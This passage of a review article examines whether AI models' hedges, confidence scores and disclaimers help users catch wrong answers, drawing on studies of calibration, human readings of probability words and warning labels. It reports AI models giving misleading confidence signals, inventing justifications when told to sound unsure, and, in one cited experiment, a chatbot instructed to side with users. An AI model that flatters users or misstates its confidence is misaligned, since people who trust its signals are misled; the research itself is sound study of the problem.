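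The formula also leaves out answers without a hedge. People may become more careful with those answers, as Kim's first-person group seemed to, or they may take the missing hedge as reassurance, as the puzzle's rise from 56 to 62 percent may suggest. The formula treats a and b as fixed, but users who learn that most hedges are false alarms may start to ignore them, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

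The required ratio also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the ratio falls by a factor of k. In the earlier example, accepting a wrong dose was nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. At 95 percent accuracy, the required ratio for first-person hedges then drops from 8.4 to 0.9, and even random hedges would be worth having. For a quiz question, where both mistakes matter equally, it stays at 8.4.

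### Which answers models hedge unprompted

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured h and f for five open-weight models. The researchers asked the models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the hedges were those an ordinary user might see.

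The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, an h/f of 2.2. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56. Missing details hardly affected how often the models hedged. When they had to guess which chief the question meant and guessed wrong, they hedged 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent for wrong answers to complete questions. They asked for the missing detail in about a third of cases. When they answered without asking, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned an assumption or a gap.

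About 56 percent of the answers these models attempted were right, so an h/f of 2.2 would be enough with either of Kim's wordings. But at the measured rates, the formula gives less than one extra correct decision per 100 answers, because three-quarters of the errors carry no hedge. Even when h/f is high enough for hedges to help, h limits how much they can help. At 95 percent accuracy, an h/f of 2.2 would fall far short of the 8.4 or 14.6 in the table.

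The models may have hedged less partly because the researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Hedges were also hard to identify. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed completely after they reread the definitions and scored the hedges again.

### How well models can rank their own answers

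A developer can add hedges to a model's answers instead of relying on the ones the model writes. It can prompt the model for a confidence score, or calculate one from the model's internal probabilities, and add a hedge when the score is low. How well this works depends on the score's AUC. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the cut-off so that half of the wrong answers get a hedge, the AUC determines what share of the right answers also get one.

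| AUC of the confidence score | Right answers hedged | h/f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 2.9 |
| 0.85 | 7% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 3.5% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50 |

Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but the table shows how quickly targeting improves near the top of the scale. A developer can also raise h/f by hedging fewer answers. With an AUC of 0.85, hedging only the most doubtful quarter of errors raises h/f from 7 to about 15, but leaves the other three-quarters without a warning.

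Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions, many of them from older models such as GPT-4, and found AUCs clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate all their errors from their knowledge, however well developers train them to report doubt.

Some newer results are better. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used 1,273 questions to test systems that give a probability for each answer option. The best systems, including a version of GPT-6 Luna, reached AUCs of about 0.90. The GPT-6 Luna version gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.90 on 979 questions, and it was wrong on 26 of them. If it used that probability to decide when to hedge, its hedges might be targeted well enough for a 95-percent-accurate assistant with first-person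 wording. But a model can score listed options more easily than answers to an open question, where it must also think of the alternatives.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models for a confidence score with each answer to open trivia questions. The AUC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These are the highest figures here, but the models made only nine and eight errors on 99 questions, so one or two different errors could change the figures noticeably. When the researchers asked for confidence again in equivalent words, between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. Whether a user sees a hedge could therefore depend on how a developer phrased a hidden instruction.

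Results for small open models are much worse. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the models gave nearly every answer the top confidence score, which resulted in AUCs between 0.53 and 0.68. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36 in four open model families. The models were more confident about invented facts than about correct ones, so hedges based on their scores would mostly be attached to correct answers.

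Flagging errors without also flagging right answers is even harder when a model is highly accurate. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered a set of examination questions in two languages and made four errors in Spanish and four in English. A rule that referred every answer below 0.90 probability for checking caught three of the errors in Spanish and all four in English, but it also flagged 34 right answers in Spanish and 41 in English. If 100 people read the Spanish answers with first-person hedges in place of these flags, and responded as Kim's participants did, together they would catch about 25 more errors and reject about 126 more right answers. A lower cut-off would flag fewer right answers, but four errors are too few to show where to set it.

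### Good calibration, poor targeting

A well-calibrated model can still be poor at signalling which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows this in recent models. Most of those tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence came within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but it was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. For Claude Fable 5, the difference was 9.3 points. Both differences were slightly larger than the best June model's 7.8 points, and still too small to be much help to someone deciding which verdicts to check.

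Calibration on one task does not carry over to another either. GPT-6 Luna was slightly underconfident on the rheumatology questions, but when it judged whether a text contained made-up information, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 points, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026).

The most extreme case comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated its average chance of success at 62 percent and succeeded on 10 percent. The selection exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those where it has overestimated its chances. But users select tasks in a similar way when they give an assistant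 the ones it says it can do.

### Doubt that models report only when asked

Poelitz and colleagues also compared ways of measuring GPT-4.1's uncertainty on 554 moves, of which 53 percent were right. Language models write by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words, called tokens. The probability of the token naming the chosen piece averaged 97 percent, so this measure almost always showed near certainty. When the researchers asked the model separately for probabilities, its average confidence in the chosen piece was 55 percent, and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Targeting stayed about the same, with an AUC of 0.644 for the token probabilities and 0.648 for the stated ones.

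The models rarely expressed this doubt in conversation. When shown the puzzle as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent, and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. The models gave general hedges on fewer than 1 percent. But GPT-5 asked twice as often about instructions the original Worker had got wrong (22 percent) as about those the Worker had got right (11 percent). That ratio is close to the one Sadi and colleagues found for hedges.

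Making a model more willing to speak up would help only with errors it has doubts about. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, both GPT-4.1's errors and its entropy rose. When they added look-alike pieces to the board, its errors rose from 19 to 50 percent, but its entropy barely changed. The model had often switched to a look-alike and was almost as confident in it as it had been in the right piece. A rule that adds a hedge when entropy is high will miss these errors, and a Helper who can't see the board is unlikely to spot them.

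The same problem occurs with trivia questions. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer each time on four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on two of its eight. A developer who adds hedges only when repeated answers disagree would leave these errors without one.

One remedy is to ask the model about alternative answers too. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, noticed that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. It might give 60 percent confidence to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and also to the claim that they were born in 1990. Their method asks for confidence in several rival answers and divides the original score by the total whenever the total exceeds 100 percent. The 60 percent becomes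 50 if two years each received 60 percent, and 10 if ten years did. Combined with a measure of how often the model repeats its answer, this cut calibration error on two sets of factual questions by 0.08 and 0.09 compared with the best rival method. It also spread out scores that had bunched at the top, so a cut-off could reject more false claims.

Training can also help. The method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raised the AUC of small Qwen models to about 0.75. The bell-curve estimate puts h/f at about 3 for that AUC when a model hedges on half its errors, which is still too low for a highly accurate assistant. Changing the instructions takes less work but is less dependable. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that prompts that bring a model's wording closer to its internal confidence mostly stop working on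 models that reason step by step before answering.

The strongest current models may do better at declining to answer than at hedging. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 percent, so it declined or only partly answered nearly all the questions it did not get right. But this rate ignores the right answers lost to refusals, so a model that declined almost everything would score well. Even LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of only 8 percent.

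Outsiders have to run such tests because developers publish little about calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration figures.

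## Which wordings do users understand and act on?

A hedge on a wrong answer helps only if it makes the reader doubt the answer. Developers have to choose what the hedge says, whether to express it in words, numbers or highlighting, and whether to apply it to the whole answer, a single claim or a single word. Plain statements such as "I am not sure" lower people's confidence in an answer. "Likely" and "possible" work less well, because readers disagree about how probable they are and models use them inconsistently. Adding a number beside the word brings readers closer to the intended meaning. But finer detail does not always help. In an experiment with medical questions, highlighting the doubtful words in an answer made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

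### How people read "likely" and "possible"

Most research on probability words concerns statements by people rather than AI. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how the public responds to such words in health information. In many of these studies, participants assigned a percentage to each word.

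| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75% and 93% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% |
| Possible, possibly | 43% | 37% and 62% |

Individual interpretations differ far more than these averages do. In the studies that reported individual answers, people read "very likely" as anything from 20 to 100 percent. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues summarise, interpretations of "possible" range from 17 to 89 percent. If an assistant writes that the daily limit for paracetamol is "likely" 4 grams, a reader who takes this to mean 55 percent will probably check the packet, while one who takes it to mean 95 percent may not.

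Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50 percent or less. One put it at 8 slopes in 100. A forecaster may call a 10 percent chance of an avalanche "likely" because that is high for an avalanche.

The seriousness of the subject can also change how people read a probability word, but the evidence on the direction is mixed. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read "possible" as more probable for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. Andreadis and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. People put the chance of a "rare" severe event at 10 percent and of a "rare" mild one at 14 percent.

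Official definitions of probability words can differ from each other and from what the public understands. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three official definitions of "likely": 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 at the UN's climate panel, and 60 to 90 at NATO. In European medicine leaflets, "rare" means a risk between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, but Andreadis and colleagues found that the public takes it to mean about 10 percent.

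Each person may interpret words like "likely" consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that found this, though other studies dispute it. If it is true, regular users could learn how probable something is when an assistant calls it "likely", provided the assistant always uses the word the same way.

These studies mostly concern the chance of an event, such as a side effect, whereas a hedge concerns the chance that an answer is right. People interpret hedges differently too. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), online workers rated how confident 10,000 AI-written sentences sounded, with five ratings for each. The researchers say a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30 percent or 70 percent confidence. To get stable averages, they kept only about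 a quarter of the ratings. Some discarded ratings were careless, but the filtering also makes readers look more alike than they are.

### How models use the same words

When asked what probability words mean, current models give roughly the same answers as people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar values for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

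But a model can define "likely" correctly and still attach it to the wrong answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models use such words. They gave the models a list of uncertainty phrases to use in their answers and recorded which phrases appeared in right and wrong answers. They then gave each phrase a score, chosen so that the average score of the phrases in an answer best predicted whether the answer was right. For comparison, they collected human readings of 115 phrases from earlier research.

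| Phrase | GPT-4o's fitted score, science quiz | Average human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |

If the scores were probabilities, a reader who saw 100 answers marked "very likely" would expect about 85 to be right, but only about 36 would be.

The true difference is probably smaller. The 11 GPT-4o scores that Duan and colleagues compare with human readings are all multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain". This suggests that the scores were stretched to fill the scale. If so, they rank the phrases but don't measure how often the answers are right. The 0 for "likely" also suggests that few answers contained the phrase. And the method pulls together the scores of phrases with similar text, which could link "likely" to "unlikely".

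GPT-4o's answers with "I think" were right more often than those with "very likely", but people took "very likely" as the stronger sign of a right answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was using phrases from a list it had been given, so its ordinary hedges may not follow this pattern.

How well the human readings work also depends on the subject. On the science quiz, they separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than two common technical measures of uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, their AUC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so a reader who took the words at face value would have tended to be more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

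Telling models to hedge when uncertain improves some models' wording much more than others'. Tao and colleagues trained a small program on their human ratings and used it to score the wording of models' answers to hard factual questions. An instruction to hedge if uncertain raised the AUC for GPT-5's wording from 0.50 to 0.53, and for Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.62 to 0.82. Refusals counted as zero confidence, so some of Claude's gain may come from declining to answer more often.

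Models also express uncertainty differently depending on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and assigned them roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. As a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The match between the hedges and the accuracy of the answers also varied widely between roles. A phrase a developer tested in one setting may therefore mean something else in another.

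### What "I am not sure" changes

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's ordinary explanations of its answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its probabilities.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's judgments |
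|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities helped indicate which answers might be wrong, but their explanations conveyed almost none of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

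In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, the wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure".

The researchers also varied the length of the replies. Some contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, about nine words. Others added a short explanation, typically 24 to 34 words in total, or a long one of 64 to 115. People were more confident in the longer replies but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation after "I am not sure" may therefore reduce the doubt that the phrase creates.

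Telling a model to sound unsure may also add errors. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who asks a model to justify a hedge may get invented reasons.

The researchers assigned explanation styles at random, so "I am not sure" did not indicate a doubtful answer. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations. However, nobody used an assistant whose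 wording always matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not change the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Warnings about doubtful answers are more useful to people who can search, ask an expert or put off the decision.

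### Words, numbers or both

A percentage avoids the disagreement over what "likely" means, and many people want one. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people preferred numerical risk information, alone or combined with words. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to favour words, while listeners tend to favour numbers.

Writers can print a number next to a probability word so that readers get both. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the report's writers meant. The researchers then measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. If a reader says 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to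 20, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent.

The average overlap was 32 percent when readers saw only the words, and 66 percent when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The range helped much less when readers had to open a table or hover over the word to see it. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed that they could hover. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight. If an assistant showed its confidence only behind an icon, many users would probably miss it too.

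Many readers gave a different range even with the stated one in front of them. The experiment tested only what readers thought the authors meant, so it can't show whether those readers would have checked more or made better decisions.

Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers can suggest more precision than a model has. People read 50 percent as a round figure, but 52 percent suggests a measurement. Some readers also find percentages hard to use. And if answers marked "very likely (90%)" are right only 60 percent of the time, adding the number to "very likely" makes the claim more precise but still wrong.

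The better form may also depend on the model. When Tao and colleagues asked for a numerical confidence score instead of hedged wording, GPT-5's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for its instructed hedges. Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for its hedges. A developer who chose numbers because readers like them would have made GPT-5's statements of confidence more informative but Claude Sonnet 4's much less so.

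### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, so it seems sensible to mark only the doubtful part. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in four groups of 48. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and none worked in medicine. They all answered the same eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. They could open links in the AI's answers or search Google from the same page.

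Four groups read the same answers. The first saw no uncertainty marks. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, generated by the model itself. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

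| Marks | Agreed when AI was right (%) | Agreed when AI was wrong (%) | Gap (points) | Own answer correct (%) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 65.7 | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 | 61.7 | 4.09 |
| Claims and arguments | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 | 64.6 | 3.96 |
| Single words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 | 64.8 | 4.16 |

Shading single words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4 to 73.0 percent (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers, so overreliance went up, underreliance went down, and people were no better at telling the two apart. A blanket warning has the opposite effect, lowering agreement with both.

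The diagram did not change agreement but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7 percent of questions, compared with 34.2 percent for people with no marks (odds ratio 0.81). They opened links on 31.8 percent, compared with 55.7 percent (odds ratio 0.42). The size of the second drop is uncertain, because the paper also gives this group's link use as 12 percent for right answers and 20 percent for wrong ones, which cannot average 31.8. Participants who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI's answer more often, on 74.3 percent of questions compared with 67.5 percent.

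The single percentage for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking, but it lowered people's confidence in their own final answers by 0.23 standard deviations. The diagram lowered confidence by 0.40 standard deviations, and shaded words had no significant effect on it. Lower confidence may have been an improvement, since people who saw no uncertainty marks rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong.

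None of the marks significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their confidence in the AI's answers. The gap between right and wrong answers looks smaller with the whole-answer bar, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Why a finer signal can reduce checking

Marking some words as doubtful implies that the others are safe. If three words of a 100-word answer are red, a reader may take the other 97 as confirmed, even when the central claim is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level marks give local reassurance. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

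The shading could also mislead readers, because a model's probability for a word depends on how else it might have continued the sentence. A word can turn red just because the model could have written "big" instead of "large", and a false claim in standard phrasing can stay white. GPT-4.1's word probabilities were similarly misleading in the puzzle experiment.

The diagram may have reduced checking for a different reason. It showed arguments on both sides with a score for each, so reading it could feel like checking. One participant did not verify an answer because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". People with the diagram took about as long as the others, so they may have spent their time reading it instead of searching. But the arguments and scores came from the same model as the answer, so a false fact the model had learned could affect all of them.

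The searches that people skipped when they had the diagram may have been mostly unnecessary, however. They searched on 33.9 percent of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7 percent of those it got right. People with no marks searched at close to the higher rate overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 64.6 percent with the diagram and 65.7 percent with no marks.

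The experiment can't show that fineness itself caused these effects, because each level had its own display and its own way of measuring uncertainty, and the researchers didn't correct the model's overconfidence. A diagram without percentages might have reduced searching just as much. The researchers tested many outcomes, and several of the significant results were modest, so the findings need to be replicated.

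### Choosing a wording

The evidence best supports a short statement about the whole answer, such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", followed by a brief explanation. "Possible" is a poor choice because readers disagree widely about what probability it means, and models assign it a higher probability than people do. If a model's confidence has proved accurate on similar questions, adding a percentage to the words should help. There is little reason to use shading based on word probabilities for factual answers. Marks on individual claims might work better if each came with a source to check, but none of these experiments tested that.

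The evidence is mixed on how much a warning about the whole answer helps. In Steyvers's analysis, people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, but the percentage bar did not help Villavicencio's participants. The difference may come from the confidence scores used. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The bar showed the model's own estimate, and some participants noticed that it did not always fit the quality of the answer.

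The bar's failure is harder to reconcile with the very similar medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which even randomly placed first-person hedges raised accuracy. Users may find a sentence in the answer harder to ignore than a bar beside it. Villavicencio and colleagues also had only 48 people per group, so they could have missed a moderate gain.

Their participants also opened links and searched the web much more often than Kim's, even when no marks prompted them to. If hedges help mainly by prompting people to check, they are less useful to people who already do.

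## Do general warnings and disclaimers work?

General warnings seem to help mainly when people can check the answer. In one experiment, a reminder under every answer helped people tell right advice from wrong on logic questions, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Other experiments found small or inconsistent effects, and in some of them the answers also differed in other ways, so the effect of the warning can't be isolated. Many recent models rarely include a disclaimer that they are not doctors, although they still usually advise people to see one.

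### What a standing notice tells the reader

A standing notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so its targeting ratio, h/f, is always 1. A newcomer can still learn something from it about how reliable the assistant is overall. If she assumes that 99 answers in 100 are right, and the notice persuades her that the figure is 90, she should then reject an answer on weaker signs of error than before, which is a change in her criterion. Her sensitivity improves only if the notice leads her to do something that exposes errors, such as opening a source. Someone who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong learns nothing new from the notice.

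A knowledge cut-off date, the point at which a model's training data end, is more useful than most notices that appear under every answer, because readers can compare it with their question. If the data end in June, the assistant's answer about a medicine may miss a recall in October, but its answer about the boiling point of water is no less reliable.

Some notices are hard to find. Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. But according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the health warning appears only after the user clicks "Show more", below all the additional advice and in smaller, lighter type.

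Models also write disclaimers themselves, putting "I am not a doctor" in only some answers. These disclaimers could mark the riskier answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether they do, using ten invented eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, the share of potentially harmful answers to a case had almost no linear correlation with the share that contained a disclaimer, so its disclaimers gave readers little information about risk.

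### The same reminder under every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people in the United States to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. For about 100 participants, all advice ended with a reminder that the AI might not know their full situation and that they should verify what it said.

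On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice alone. The researchers divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, counting only cases where the person's own answer had differed from the advice. The reminder raised this ratio significantly, but two more elaborate methods, highlighting doubtful words and leaving readers to work out the conclusion, did not.

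Such a ratio can be misleading, because it may rise even when a warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount. If people accept 90 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.29. If both rates fall by 20 points, the ratio rises to 1.40, although the gap between them stays the same. An equal drop can't explain the result on the logic questions, where the two rates moved in opposite directions. But that result comes from only two questions, and people's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

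When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder made them move their estimates less towards the advice, but they were no better at following the advice only when it would help. The results probably differed between the tasks because people could reread the logic argument and find the flaw, but couldn't count beans hidden in a photograph.

People can still accept many wrong answers after reading a notice. In Kim's medical experiment, participants who saw no hedges accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers even though they had read a notice. The experiment had no comparison group without the notice, so it can't show whether the notice helped.

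A more specific warning had a clearer effect in an older study of voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked four simulated assistants questions about medicines. The assistants always gave harmful advice, but some answers ended with a spoken warning not to act before talking to a physician. People who heard the warning were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional first. The warning named an action and was harder to miss than small print. Because all the advice was harmful, the study can't show whether people would have been equally wary of good advice. It also recorded only what people said they would do.

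Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without clearly changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These banners did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

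The explicit warnings may still have had a small benefit. The margins of error are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and before the experiment the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They also did not test a warning about factual mistakes, which people may find easier to act on than a warning about flattery.

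### Do disclaimers create overconfidence?

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can backfire because people take them as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 participants, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, health and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Half of the ratings were of texts with persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

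Participants rated their trust in each text, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, all from 1 to 5. The average influence rating was 3.23 for disclaimers in ordinary type, 3.40 for bold, 3.26 for the banner, and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. The differences between placements were not significant.

The score of 3.12 is a problem for the study, because people reported moderate influence from a disclaimer they had not seen. They may have been rating the text in general, or remembering disclaimers from other texts. Similarly, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people who had chatted without an AI label later reported having seen one. People's own reports are therefore weak evidence of whether they noticed a disclaimer or label.

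Todkar's data do not support the claim that disclaimers create overconfidence. Average trust was high, at 3.94, but the paper doesn't compare trust in texts with and without a disclaimer. The experiment also didn't vary the texts' accuracy, so it can't show that people trusted them too much. The claim rests on written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Some people may well react this way, but the study can't show how many do or whether they then accept more errors.

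The evidence that people ignore familiar banners is equally weak. For the texts about AI, average influence was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, but each average comes from only about 40 ratings.

### Tone and disclaimers in medical answers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers judged ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate, but no clinician checked these judgments. Eight answers were meant to sound confident and seven tentative. Seven of the 15 had a disclaimer.

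For each exchange, people rated from 1 to 7 whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow its advice. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each exchange.

| | Sounded confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 4.0 | 2.6 |
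| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Readers rated tentative answers as sounding as confident as the others. Inaccurate advice lowered the ratings, so readers may have been judging how convincing the content was instead of the phrasing. The tentative wording may also have been too mild to notice. One answer counted as tentative because it described a headache with disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and the researchers did not check beforehand that readers could notice the difference in tone.

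In six exchanges, people rated their willingness to follow the advice significantly lower than its confidence, after correction for the number of tests. Four of the six answers were inaccurate. The largest difference was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", which scored 4.00 for confidence and 2.44 for willingness to follow. The other two were accurate answers about the feverish child, where people may have wanted a doctor whatever the chatbot advised. People can evidently find an answer confident and still reject it. But the two scores come from different questions, so the size of the difference has no clear meaning.

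The effect of disclaimers is harder to judge. Between 50 and 89 percent of people said they would seek a second opinion after answers with a disclaimer, and between 41 and about 88 percent after answers without one. Six of the seven disclaimers were on accurate answers, while four of the five inaccurate answers had none. People may therefore have wanted a second opinion on answers without disclaimers because the advice was bad, which could have hidden any benefit of the warnings. The disclaimers also varied in strength, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order.

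### Explaining what might be wrong

A system can instead name a particular weakness, such as an outdated source or a one-sided account. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues tested this in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024). They had 160 online workers each read ten short answers and rate them on four-point scales. Some answers were sound, and others contained factual errors, bias or gaps. Most came with the source and the system's confidence, and some of these also had a note about limitations.

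The researchers made some of these explanations inaccurate. The source didn't support the answer, the stated confidence was low for a right answer or high for a flawed one, and the note described an irrelevant problem. For example, the note on an answer about a controversial subject might warn that the question was ambiguous.

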